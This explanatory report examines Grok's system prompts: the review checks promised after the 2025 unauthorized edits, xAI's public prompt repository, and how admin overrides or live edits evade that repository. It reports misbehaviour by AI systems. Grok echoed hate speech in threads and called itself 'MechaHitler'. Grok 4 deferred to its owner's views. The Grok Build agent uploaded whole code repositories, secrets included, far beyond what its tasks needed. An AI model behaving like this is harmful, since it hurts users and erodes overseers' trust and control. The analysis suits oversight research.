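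Whether this check would have stopped the February edit depends on which of Babuschkin's posts is accurate. If the employee acted alone, a second person would have had a good chance of catching the line, because an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump is hard to miss when it is the only change. If reviewers overlooked the line in a larger update, xAI already had a review process and needed a better one. It could have required engineers to submit prompt edits separately from other code and sent them to people who knew what to look for. A simple script that flagged any new line naming a public figure would also have helped.

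In May the rule already existed, so the new checks had to close whatever route the editor used to get around it.

An administrator's power to override the review rule is one possible way around it. GitHub lets a company apply the rule to administrators too, which would block a direct override, but an administrator can usually switch the rule off, make the edit and switch it back on. Requiring two administrators to approve any change to the setting would be safer. At a minimum, the system should immediately alert someone whom the administrator doesn't control. If the May editor used an override, an alert at 3:15 in the morning might have limited the damage, but it wouldn't have prevented the edit.

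Emergency changes are harder to deal with because companies need them. OpenAI's late Sunday edit to its system prompt was a sensible emergency change, and a company can't always wait for a reviewer to be available. A common compromise lets one person make the change but alerts colleagues at once and reverses it unless a second person approves it soon afterwards. A one-hour limit might have shortened the May incident considerably if the editor had used the emergency route. It would have been less useful in February if the employee thought bad publicity about Musk was an emergency and a colleague agreed. The company has to define an emergency narrowly, or the exception becomes the normal way to edit a prompt.

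The strongest protection against the May edit would have been to deploy prompts only from reviewed commits. The review system would digitally sign each approved file, and the servers would reject any prompt without a valid signature, including one pasted directly into the live settings. This would have blocked the edit if the editor had bypassed the repository, but not if the editor had used an override that also produced a valid signature.

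A signing system would not have stopped the February line if reviewers had approved it, because the line would have carried a valid signature. It also would not catch an instruction that reaches the model through a separate tool, as some people suspected in May, unless xAI applied the same rule to the tool. A company also needs to separate the job of running the signing system from the job of writing prompts.

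If the edits were in the prompt files, I think separate review of prompt changes, no override by a single person, and servers that accept only approved text would together probably have stopped both. None of these measures is unusual, but they take time, which may matter to a company that often uses its prompt to fix embarrassing answers within hours.

Even well-designed software can't make a reviewer disagree. Colleagues may approve each other's changes out of habit, or a junior engineer may hesitate to reject a senior one's edit. A reviewer who believes that the owner wants a change may not ask whether anyone requested it, a problem especially relevant to instructions about Musk.

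### What xAI has shown of the checks and the monitoring team

*Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reported that xAI "added unspecified checks" to its review process, but xAI had only said in its statement that it would add them. The congressional letter included a question about which checks xAI had put in place. I know of no public answer that describes a required second approval, limits on overrides or a rule for emergencies.

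xAI's risk framework, published in December 2025, comes closest to describing the promised checks. The company assigns "risk owners" who must carry out regular audits and watch for critical incidents, and it says employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The framework does not mention second approval for prompt edits, but it mostly concerns catastrophic risks, so the omission is weak evidence that this check doesn't exist. xAI also says it "may perform a post-mortem" after a significantly harmful event, wording that doesn't commit it to writing or publishing one.

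There is a little more evidence of monitoring. In the framework, xAI describes automated alerts and says that it observes Grok's public interactions on X so that it can respond quickly. In a letter to a Senate committee about child safety, xAI also mentions investment in "proactive monitoring of public interactions with Grok". Some monitoring seems to exist, at least by the company's own account, but xAI does not say in either passage whether it has a team on duty around the clock, how many people work on it or how fast they respond.

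In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts gave xAI an F for governance and accountability, and the institute wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". xAI had not answered the institute's survey, so the institute could have missed a team that xAI never described in public. A group that monitors Grok's answers also might not count as a safety team.

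Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 are a more direct test of the promise. According to the U.S. Senate letter, Grok repeated a trope popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour. Less than two months earlier, xAI had promised a team to handle this kind of failure. Either the team was not yet working or it was too slow to prevent a conspicuous run of posts.

### Changes that the people in charge approve

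Review ensures that somebody else has agreed to a change, but that person can approve a bad one. OpenAI's sycophantic update passed several stages of review, and the company launched it despite its own testers' doubts. News From The States' *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism* reported that Musk blamed the July 2025 posts on a "system prompt regression". A regression is a change that makes something worse, and an approved edit can cause one as easily as an unauthorized one.

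If xAI's management wanted Grok to favor Musk's opinions, the promised checks would not stop it. An engineer would write the instruction, a colleague would approve it, the servers would accept it as reviewed, and the log would contain no irregularities. The edit would be authorized, but it would affect users in the same way as an unauthorized one.

A reviewer could refuse, but would have few places to appeal within the company. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, says that Musk's shares let him elect a majority of the board, and that SpaceX intends to rely on exemptions from some of the governance rules for listed companies. Kim's lawsuit may also discourage reviewers from objecting, whatever the court decides, because he says he lost his job for objecting. Pressure against an instruction that management wants would therefore have to come mostly from people outside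 the company who can see the instruction.

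## What did xAI put on GitHub, and has it kept it up to date?

xAI opened the grok-prompts repository alongside its statement of May 15, 2025, so that outsiders could read Grok's instructions without coaxing them out of the chatbot. The company updated the files often that summer and less often in the fall. It then apparently left them alone from December 2025 until at least July 2026, even though Grok 4.20 came out in the meantime.

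### The first release

Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), an article on a Chinese cloud company's developer site, lists files for four products: the Grok 3 chat assistant, the DeepSearch research feature, the "Grok Explain" feature on X and the Grok bot. The assistant's file is named grok3_official0330_p1.j2. The .j2 extension marks it as a Jinja template, and "0330" probably stands for March 30. If so, the assistant's prompt was almost seven weeks old when xAI published it, and the South Africa edit, which affected the bot, had not changed it.

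Most of the assistant's prompt is routine. It lists what Grok can do, such as analyzing someone's X profile or reading an uploaded PDF, and tells Grok to explain to users how to make it forget an earlier conversation. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* highlighted a stranger instruction, which tells Grok that it is "extremely skeptical". xAI had approved this text, as it had the line Newsday found about not deferring to mainstream authority or media.

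Readers therefore learned something about the prompt xAI wanted but nothing about the unauthorized one, because xAI had removed that text before it published anything. If xAI had committed the altered prompt first and then the repaired one, GitHub would have shown the exact difference, and nobody would have had to rely on Grok's own accounts of the edit.

xAI released the files under the GNU Affero General Public License, version 3, which is meant for software. Anyone may copy and adapt them. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks GitHub projects, explains that people who do so must share their own versions on the same terms, even if they only run them as an online service. The license binds people who reuse xAI's text. It doesn't oblige xAI, as the owner, to publish its next prompt.

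The release left out several things that influence Grok's answers. It didn't show what xAI's software filled into the templates for a particular user. The assistant's prompt mentions web search in a sentence, but xAI omitted the technical descriptions the model receives, which explain how to call each tool. Filters that block requests or answers are separate from the prompt, as is training, which may have made Grok more guarded about Musk and Trump in April 2025.

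The repository's coverage grew a little over the following months. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed prompts for Grok 4 on grok.com and X, Grok 3, Grok Explain and the Grok bot, and the prefixes that xAI adds before API customers' prompts. The institute wrote that xAI was releasing the full text of the prompt "used across its Grok product suite". That seems to overstate the release, since templates are not the full text and the institute's own list has no entry for image generation.

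### How people have used the prompts

In early July 2025, users complained that Grok had moved to the right. It told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Fortune (2025) reported that Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that educates people about AI, traced the shift to a new instruction in the prompt to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, also quoted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The repository let people cite the wording of these instructions, which they could only have suspected from Grok's answers.

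The GitHub repository also let people follow very small edits. When xAI repaired Grok 4 later that month, it committed an instruction that Grok should avoid searching for its own identity or preferences and should not trust outside sources about them. Willison noticed that xAI later added the words "even when asked", a change that would be very hard to detect from Grok's replies.

*The New York Times* tested how Grok's system prompts affected its answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API and system prompts from various dates to recreate older versions of the chatbot. The repository is the obvious place to get such prompts, because GitHub keeps every version that xAI commits.

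One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June, Grok told an X user that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. Musk then accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the July 6 prompt, which included an instruction to be politically incorrect, Grok answered that data since 2016 linked the left with more violent incidents.

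xAI changed course several times in the next nine days. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that answers moved significantly to the left just after Grok's antisemitic posts in early July, when xAI first updated the prompt, and that the company reversed this within days. On July 8, for example, Grok said that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By July 11 it was calling that idea "subjective fluff" and insisting on two. On July 15, The Decoder adds, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

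The overall result was more mixed than these examples suggest. FlowingData (2025), a blog about data visualization, quotes the newspaper's finding that by July 11 more than half of the answers to the 41 questions had moved to the right, particularly on the government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. People can read the instructions in a published prompt, but they still have to test the model to learn their effect. Someone who read a line about distrusting the media, for example, would probably not have predicted that it might come with a leftward shift on abortion.

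The reporters also tested the business version of Grok, which runs without the instructions xAI writes for the public version. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to ChatGPT's or Google Gemini's. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant results from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison is good evidence that the slant came from the prompts and not from training. It doesn't show that xAI intended each shift, and since xAI was trying to make Grok less "woke", it presumably did not want the shifts to the left.

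The method also has weaknesses. On X, the Grok bot receives the thread it is replying to, which can affect its answer, but a survey question sent through the API includes no thread. Counting the answers that moved left or right doesn't measure how far they moved. The recreated versions are only as accurate as the prompts behind them. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on lines it had never put in the repository, so the early July version the newspaper tested may not match the one that ran on X.

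### From the repository to a courtroom

In January 2026, users were creating sexualized images of women and children with Grok. *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* examined the safety instructions in the repository, which take precedence over everything else Grok receives. They prohibit helping anyone who clearly intends to create or distribute child sexual abuse material. But they also tell Grok to "assume good intent" when someone asks for images of young women, and not to assume the worst without evidence. The article argues that these rules could make abusive images more likely. xAI had not yet announced a fix, and the published rules were among the few parts of the system that a reporter could check.

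Similar wording has since turned up in a lawsuit against xAI. Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, sued in June 2026 over sexualized images that users had made of her with Grok. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) describes the system prompt as central to her claim. Her lawyers say the prompt told Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should assume good intent, and that Grok therefore processed requests other chatbots would refuse. They argue that xAI is responsible for how it designed, trained and instructed the model.

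News reports disagree about whether the court document disclosed anything new. GDN Online calls the instructions "internal prompts", and an August 3 *ComputerWeekly* headline, listed on NewsNow's *Grok News* page, said that the document "reveals" them. But AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk's xAI*, which summarizes the claim, refers to "publicly posted instructions". The lawyers seem to have used text that anyone could read, because the phrase about good intent was already in the public repository in January.

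xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, denies liability. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that in its defense, dated October 29, the company said it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". That concerns what users typed, whereas the system prompt is the company's own text. The argument that other images of Asato were obviously fictitious doesn't depend on the prompt at all.

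Asato replied that the company admits it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details". If this is accurate, the picture also depends on a step that rewrites the user's request, and that step may have its own instructions. The Future of Life Institute's list of the repository's contents includes no such instructions. The published safety rules may therefore explain why Grok accepted a request, but not everything it added.

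### What xAI promised about updates

xAI never gave the public a firm schedule. Its May statement set no deadline for publishing changes. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reported that the company would publish a changelog too. This may simply refer to the history that GitHub keeps of each commit. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that xAI had promised to update the prompts regularly. When xAI repaired Grok 4 that month, it said it had shared the details on GitHub "for transparency".

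xAI's risk framework of December 30, 2025, relies on system prompts as a safeguard but does not commit the company to publishing them, so xAI could stop updating the repository without departing from the framework. A promise in the framework would have carried more weight than one on X, because the California law that the framework cites requires large AI developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

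### The updates slow down and stop

The busiest known period for updates was July 2025, when xAI was fixing a series of embarrassing failures. As of late October, xAI's GitHub page listed its last update as September 2. The company changed the safety instructions at least once more, in about November, according to the January article.

After that, the updates seem to have stopped. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse listed the last commit as six months old, and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index dated the last update to December 2025. Even so, SourcePulse called the repository "actively updated" on the same page that rated it "Inactive", and the institute still described the releases as regular. These descriptions may be left over from 2025, when they were more accurate.

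In May 2025, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* named xAI and Anthropic as two of the few companies that publish the system prompts of their chat products. In April 2026, however, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that does. xAI had not taken its old files down, so whether it still counts depends on whether publishing prompts includes keeping them current. A prompt for a model that xAI has since replaced isn't much use to someone who wants Grok's current instructions, and for that reader Willison's description seems better.

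Grok 4.20 is the clearest gap in xAI's published prompts. The model was out by April 2026, when an outside collection called *System Prompts Leaks* included prompts for "Grok 4.2", including variations for different personalities. It has more prompts to publish than earlier models because its agents have separate instructions. People who wanted to read them had to use leaked text, much as they had relied on prompts extracted from Grok before May 2025.

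The gap also covers xAI's response to the image scandal. Claims Journal reports that in mid-January the company restricted image editing and blocked users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing where this is illegal. It may have done so with filters or ordinary code. If it also changed the prompt, those edits would be some of the most important since the repository opened, but the public has no official copy of them.

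Newer products add to the problem. In August 2026, Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) recorded new documentation for "Grok Bot", a set of AI teammates that work on a persistent cloud computer. Despite its name, Grok Bot is separate from the @grok account on X, so the old file for the X bot doesn't show how xAI instructs the new product.

The dated accounts of the repository end in July 2026, so its state in December 2026 is uncertain. If xAI has committed nothing since then, Grok 4.6 has no official published prompt either, and the newest files in the repository are about a year old.

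Outsiders are still interested in the repository, which had 3,566 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) in October 2025 and 4,135 by the end of May 2026. But the invitation to give feedback seems to have led to little discussion. The October page showed 46 open issues (comments and complaints) and 25 open pull requests (proposed changes). xAI might read such suggestions without replying, and some may not deserve a reply. In the month before SourcePulse's count, people opened three more issues and no pull requests, though they have less reason to comment on a prompt that xAI may no longer use.

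### Grok Build

xAI has published the instructions for one other product more thoroughly. Grok Build is a coding agent, a program that uses Grok to write and edit software on a programmer's computer. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) recounts how researchers caught it uploading users' entire code repositories to xAI's cloud storage, sometimes with passwords and other secrets in them. In one test the model needed 192 kilobytes of data for its task, and the program uploaded about 5 gigabytes.

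On July 14, 2026, Musk promised to delete the uploaded data and to make the program open source after a security audit. The company soon released the code as open source in SpaceXAI's *xai-org/grok-build*, under the same GitHub account as grok-prompts. As in May 2025, it published material to regain trust after a scandal. xAI was therefore still using its GitHub account in the months when it had apparently stopped updating Grok's chat prompts.

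The prompts for Grok Build are part of the program's code. The prompts for its sub-agents, which handle parts of a job for the main agent, include an instruction not to reveal them to users, though anyone can now read them on GitHub. The main agent's prompt has no such instruction. Programmers can also build the program from the published code and so know which prompts their own copy contains, a considerable advantage over grok-prompts.

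But the published code doesn't determine everything the program does. Huxiu reports that xAI stopped the uploads with a switch on its own servers and that the upload code is still in the program. The company could also add text to a request after it leaves the programmer's computer.

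## Did the repository show the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025?

The repository did not contain the instructions that xAI blamed. On July 8, 2025, less than two months after xAI began publishing its prompts, the Grok bot praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". People who checked the public files found a new line that encouraged politically incorrect claims, and many concluded that it was the cause. xAI later traced the posts to three other, unpublished lines.

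### The published change and the posts

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, xAI added several lines to the public prompts at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time that Sunday. They included instructions to assume media bias and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Another line barred Grok from mentioning these instructions unless a user asked directly.

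The worst posts came on Tuesday. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's Texas floods. NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that appeared to be the source of the screenshot. Grok pointed to the surname on an X account it had tagged, Steinberg, and added "every damn time". When asked what it meant, it replied that the name was Jewish and listed a series of stereotypes. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories.

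Harwell and Tiku reported in *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate*, for *The Washington Post*, that governments reacted quickly. A Turkish court ordered a nationwide block on Grok after it insulted President Erdogan, and Poland's digital minister said his government would push the European Union to investigate.

By Tuesday evening, Grok was answering only with pictures. Peters noted in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* that by 9:50 p.m. Eastern, xAI had also removed from GitHub the line about politically incorrect claims.

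### What people concluded from the public files

The line that xAI had just deleted seemed the likely cause. NPR wrote that Grok's behavior "appeared to stem from" the weekend's update, and PolitiFact pointed to the same public instructions. On July 10, Simon Willison's best guess was that the lines on media bias and political incorrectness were the root of the problem (Willison, 2025).

The guess was sensible because the wording was new, it concerned a relevant subject, and xAI had removed it on the day of the posts. But the deletion is weaker evidence than it looks, because xAI seems to have stopped the bot's text replies before it changed the file. A company in that position might well delete anything that looked bad, whether or not it had found the cause.

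The dates also fit poorly with the idea that the new lines caused the change in Grok's answers. Between Musk's announcement on Friday and the publication of the new lines on Sunday evening, Grok had already told a user that Jewish executives "still dominate" the leadership of major Hollywood studios, and that critics linked this to progressive content some people see as subversive. In the same few days it blamed cuts backed by Musk and Trump for deaths in the Texas floods, so its answers did not simply favor Musk. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, quotes an X user who found it funny that the public prompts "haven't changed" even though Grok's political answers had. That user suspected that the sources Grok was retrieving were responsible. xAI might also have put the new lines into use before publishing them, or changed the model itself.

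Wyatt Walls, who had publicized the February edit, doubted that the deleted line was responsible. He pointed out that xAI had made a much larger change two days earlier, removing warnings to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. This was a better clue, since xAI's eventual explanation was about how the bot treated other people's posts. A close reader could therefore find clues in the public record, but could not determine the cause from it. Harwell and Tiku described researchers searching xAI's public code for an answer that might equally lie in the training data, the feedback from human raters or the sources Grok consulted.

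### xAI's explanation of July 12

xAI posted its explanation from the Grok account late on Friday night, July 11, in California, which was already July 12 in the eastern United States. It apologized for the bot's "horrific behavior". The root cause, according to the post that iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, was an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", and was independent of the language model behind the bot.

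Upstream code handles a request before the model receives it, and in this case it presumably included the step that assembles the prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and unexpectedly brought in "a set of deprecated instructions". Deprecated instructions are still in the code but are no longer supposed to be used. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at about 3 p.m. on July 8.

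xAI ran what it called ablations to find which of the old instructions had caused the posts. In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system at a time and check whether the fault persists. xAI identified three "operative lines". The table lists them beside the two published lines that outsiders had suspected.

| Instruction | In the public repository by July 12? | Did xAI blame it? |
|---|---|---|
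| Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Yes, from July 6 | No |
| Do not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Yes, added on July 6 and removed on July 8 | No |
| "You are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | No | Yes |
| Understand the tone, context and language of a post, and reflect them in the reply | No | Yes |
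| Reply "just like a human" and keep it engaging | No | Yes |

The Grok bot replies inside public threads, and its input includes the earlier posts. The last two lines would probably be harmless on most of X, but in a thread full of neo-Nazis, a reply that reflects the tone of the conversation will sound like a neo-Nazi wrote it. xAI wrote that the lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread", and that in trying to be engaging it sometimes ignored its core values. The line about giving offense would have removed another restraint.

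This account fits Musk's July 9 statement that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". It also fits a report in thezvi's post that the public bot had gone wrong while the private chat assistant, which has no thread of strangers' posts to imitate, behaved normally.

xAI did not call the change unauthorized in any of the passages that Engadget and iHeart reproduce. It described the effects as undesired and unexpected, which suggests an ordinary software accident, and it identified neither an author nor a reviewer. Perhaps somebody did review the update, as xAI had promised in May, and didn't realize that it would revive old instructions. It is also possible that the new checks covered only the prompt files, in which case an engineer could have changed the surrounding code without breaking any rule.

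The explanation was still much more useful than the one in May, because xAI quoted the lines, gave a start time and said the update had been live for 16 hours. But parts of it are hard to reconcile with other evidence. The 16 hours don't cover the replies about Hollywood, which came before the old instructions returned. xAI also said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating at once, yet it left the bot running until mid-afternoon. Even if the company noticed them just before noon Pacific time, a monitoring team would have had about three hours to switch the bot off.

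When xAI describes the instructions' effects, it quotes one as "follow the tone and context", but those words don't match the line it lists a few sentences earlier. The quotation is probably just a loose paraphrase. Anyone could have checked if xAI had published the file and its history.

### A public record of the repair but not of the fault

Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending politically correct people and did not find it. He corrected his earlier guess and called xAI's manual updates "clearly not adequate for the job".

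The automatic updates he wanted would have shown xAI's weekend changes on time if xAI put them into use before Sunday evening. But they might not have shown the lines xAI blamed. If the upstream code added those lines to the prompt later, software that copies the prompt template to GitHub would have missed them. To include them, xAI would have had to publish the text as the model received it, with at least the users' own words removed.

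Someone who followed only the repository would have seen xAI forbid Grok to parrot other posts, but not the earlier lines that had encouraged it to do so. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a paper on what users think of system prompts, reproduces edits to Grok's published prompt from that week. On July 12, xAI added the line "You never parrot the crap from context", obviously in response to the instruction to reflect the tone of a thread.

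xAI also put the suspected line back. The revised prompt in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* again permits politically incorrect claims, but now wants "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" behind them. It also extends the assumption of bias from the media to users of X, and allows Grok to ignore a user who demands a partisan answer to a political question. xAI would hardly have restored the permission within a week if it had thought the line caused the posts.

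The published line may still have contributed to the posts. It was presumably in the running prompt along with the old instructions, and the two together may have had a worse effect than either alone. xAI published no results from its ablations, so outsiders can't tell whether it tested the combination.

Reports conflict about what later happened to this permission. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI's update of July 15 seemed to remove it again, while *The New York Times* reports that xAI restored it that day. The most likely reason is that Grok has several prompts, and a change reported in one may not apply to the others. On July 11, The Decoder found the permission in the prompt for the newly released Grok 4, although xAI had removed it from Grok 3's.

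### Could a prompt have done this alone?

In a comment that Willison added to his July 10 post, the software developer Ian Bicking called it "very credulous" to attribute the episode to an edited system prompt. He argued that a similar edit can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism, and that if the edit did unlock the behavior in Grok, xAI took a much looser approach to safety than its rivals.

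Several observers also doubted that the deleted line explained the posts. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a likelier cause. He said that if one line of the prompt was all that had kept Grok from such posts, that was like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. thezvi was very confident that adding the same line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced similar posts.

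One of the two main theories about training was that xAI had trained Grok on the replies Musk got in June, when he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The other was that the bot was already running Grok 4, a day or two before the official launch. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected this but couldn't be sure. According to Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Walls thought so too, partly because the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. Read guessed that a badly worded prompt and new training data had both contributed. He noted that retraining is expensive, which counts somewhat against the first theory.

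All of these people were writing before xAI named the unpublished lines, so they were judging only the published one. They seem to have been right about it, and xAI's explanation in effect supports them. The unpublished lines are a more plausible trigger, particularly the one about matching the tone of a thread. If the private assistant was running the same model and stayed normal, that also suggests the cause was specific to the bot's setup. This evidence would be weaker if the bot had moved to Grok 4 early.

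Bicking's second point still holds after the correction. None of the three lines is an instruction to hate anyone. A company could give a chatbot all three and reasonably expect it to be a bit rude and talk like the people around it, but still refuse to recommend genocide. xAI's later tests of Grok 4.20 suggest that training can provide that sort of resistance.

xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is probably true of what changed on July 7 but misleading about why the change did so much harm. On the night of the posts, xAI itself said that X users helped it find where "training could be improved".

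Outsiders had little evidence to check any of this against. Nolan (2025) found in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had published no safety testing for Grok 4 or its predecessors. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Such tests would not necessarily measure how easily a prompt could make the model produce antisemitic content, and a complete, current set of prompts would not have shown this either.

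### Grok 4 looks up its owner

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of July 9, and users soon noticed that it sometimes consulted Musk before giving an opinion. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a test that Willison and others repeated. Asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word limit, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its working notes. Similar searches turned up for abortion and immigration, but a question about the best type of mango produced none. The phrasing mattered as well. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a longer answer with a table of arguments for and against.

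The published prompt did not tell Grok to do this and did not mention Musk's opinions. For controversial questions, it told Grok to look for sources that represented "all parties and stakeholders". Willison guessed that Grok used Musk's views as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this behavior. Read mentioned the related possibility that Grok interpreted "stakeholders" to include its owner.

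The repository had no line about Musk, which a week earlier would have been fairly good evidence for Willison's guess. It was weaker evidence after the MechaHitler episode, because xAI had just shown that the bot could run on instructions that were not in the public files. Grok 4's displayed searches were more helpful, because people could watch the behavior happen and vary the question.

xAI confirmed the main part of the guess. By July 13 it had added a developer's comment to the published prompt, which The Decoder quotes, saying that forming opinions from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". Two days later the company explained on X that the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said so as to align itself with the company.

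The same statement addressed a second fault. Field reported in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* that Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, had been giving its surname as Hitler after its web searches turned up the "MechaHitler" meme. This was a further consequence of the July 8 posts, and it reached users through search results after xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for them.

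xAI committed a fix for each fault: the line about independent analysis, and the one telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Willison found both commits on July 15, the day of the statement, and could compare xAI's summary with the wording it had actually added. Anyone with access to Grok 4 could then ask the original questions again.

In this case, the repository worked as xAI had promised in May. The company described a problem, published the edit it had made in response, and left a dated record that others could quote and criticize. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological bias in language models, reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that includes the line about identity and uses it as the neutral baseline for an experiment. It calls this text the original prompt "as deployed by xAI". That is probably accurate, but xAI had good reason to publish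 these particular edits promptly because they were its answer to the criticism.

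## Which kinds of tampering can a public prompt repository reveal?

A public repository can readily expose a bad edit made through the published file. It can also expose a later attempt to rewrite the repository's history, if someone outside the company kept an earlier copy. But an edit made directly on the live service doesn't change the repository, and neither does a change to Grok's training or search tools. Readers also can't tell from the repository whether a published file ever reached the servers.

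### A bad edit in the published file

If an employee adds a slanted sentence to the prompt file and the company publishes it, GitHub shows the sentence as an added line, next to whatever it replaced. Outsiders can then quote the exact words instead of inferring them from Grok's answers. They can also do so quickly. xAI published its instruction about media bias on a Sunday evening in July 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) had reported on it by Tuesday morning in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

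Readers can't tell whether a line in a published prompt was ordered by a manager or added by an employee without approval. In July 2025 xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so even the name on a commit might have belonged to the person who copied the line rather than the person who wrote it.

A harmful line can also look harmless. Few readers would have objected if xAI had published the instruction to reply "just like a human", which it later blamed for antisemitic posts. And in a large update, outsiders can overlook a sentence, as xAI's own reviewers reportedly did in February.

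### An edit made only on the live service

Someone with access to the running prompt can add a sentence to it without changing the public file, whose latest commit will still be the last approved one. In one respect, this unchanged file is worse than no repository, because a person who notices strange answers and checks it will find nothing wrong and may look for the cause elsewhere. Outsiders made a similar mistake in July 2025, when they blamed a published line for posts that xAI traced to unpublished lines.

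Weeks without a commit may therefore mean either that xAI changed nothing or that nobody copied the changes to the repository. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, compared the repository to the code for X's recommendation algorithm, which X had also put on GitHub. According to the commenter, X had published only a subset of that code, "frozen in time".

### A published file that nobody deployed

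xAI could also commit a change that never reaches users. Suppose that after public complaints it adds a rule against one-sided answers to the public file, but nobody puts the rule on the servers, through neglect or on purpose. Outsiders see a quick response to criticism, complete with a date and exact wording. If Grok's answers stay one-sided, they can't tell whether the model is ignoring the rule or never received it.

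Nothing links the published file to the running service. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on what AI providers disclose after they deploy a model, includes an audit checklist with an item on whether the company hosting a model exposes "immutable deployment identifiers or content-hashed deployments" and keeps records of past deployments. A content hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. If xAI attached the hash of the current prompt template to each of Grok's answers, anyone could compute the hash of the published file and see whether the two matched. Readers would still be relying on xAI's own report, but a false hash would be a specific lie that the company's engineers could recognize.

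### A change in another layer

Grok's answers also depend on its training, on filters and on retrieval, the step that fetches posts and web pages. A change to any of these would not appear in the prompt file. Such a change may have happened in the weeks after the February edit.

In tests that The Decoder ran in April 2025, Grok declined to name the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. It also questioned the definition of misinformation and argued that the label might cover opinions that depart from a "mainstream narrative". Grok was guarded on other subjects too, saying that the threat from climate change depended on "perspective and priorities", whereas ChatGPT emphasized the scientific consensus. But it did not always protect Trump. When asked whether he was amplifying Russian propaganda, Grok 3 replied that his rhetoric "risks legitimizing disinformation".

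xAI said the prompt was unchanged, and The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment to the probabilities of particular outputs. Grok 2 and Grok 3 were both cautious about the misinformation question, which counts a little against further training, because xAI would have had to retrain two separate models, one of which it had already replaced. A change to something they shared, such as a search tool or a filter, would have been simpler.

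Besides an ordinary model update, web search is a possible innocent explanation. By April there were many articles online about Grok's remarks on Musk, and a model that searches before it answers may have given more cautious answers after retrieving some of them.

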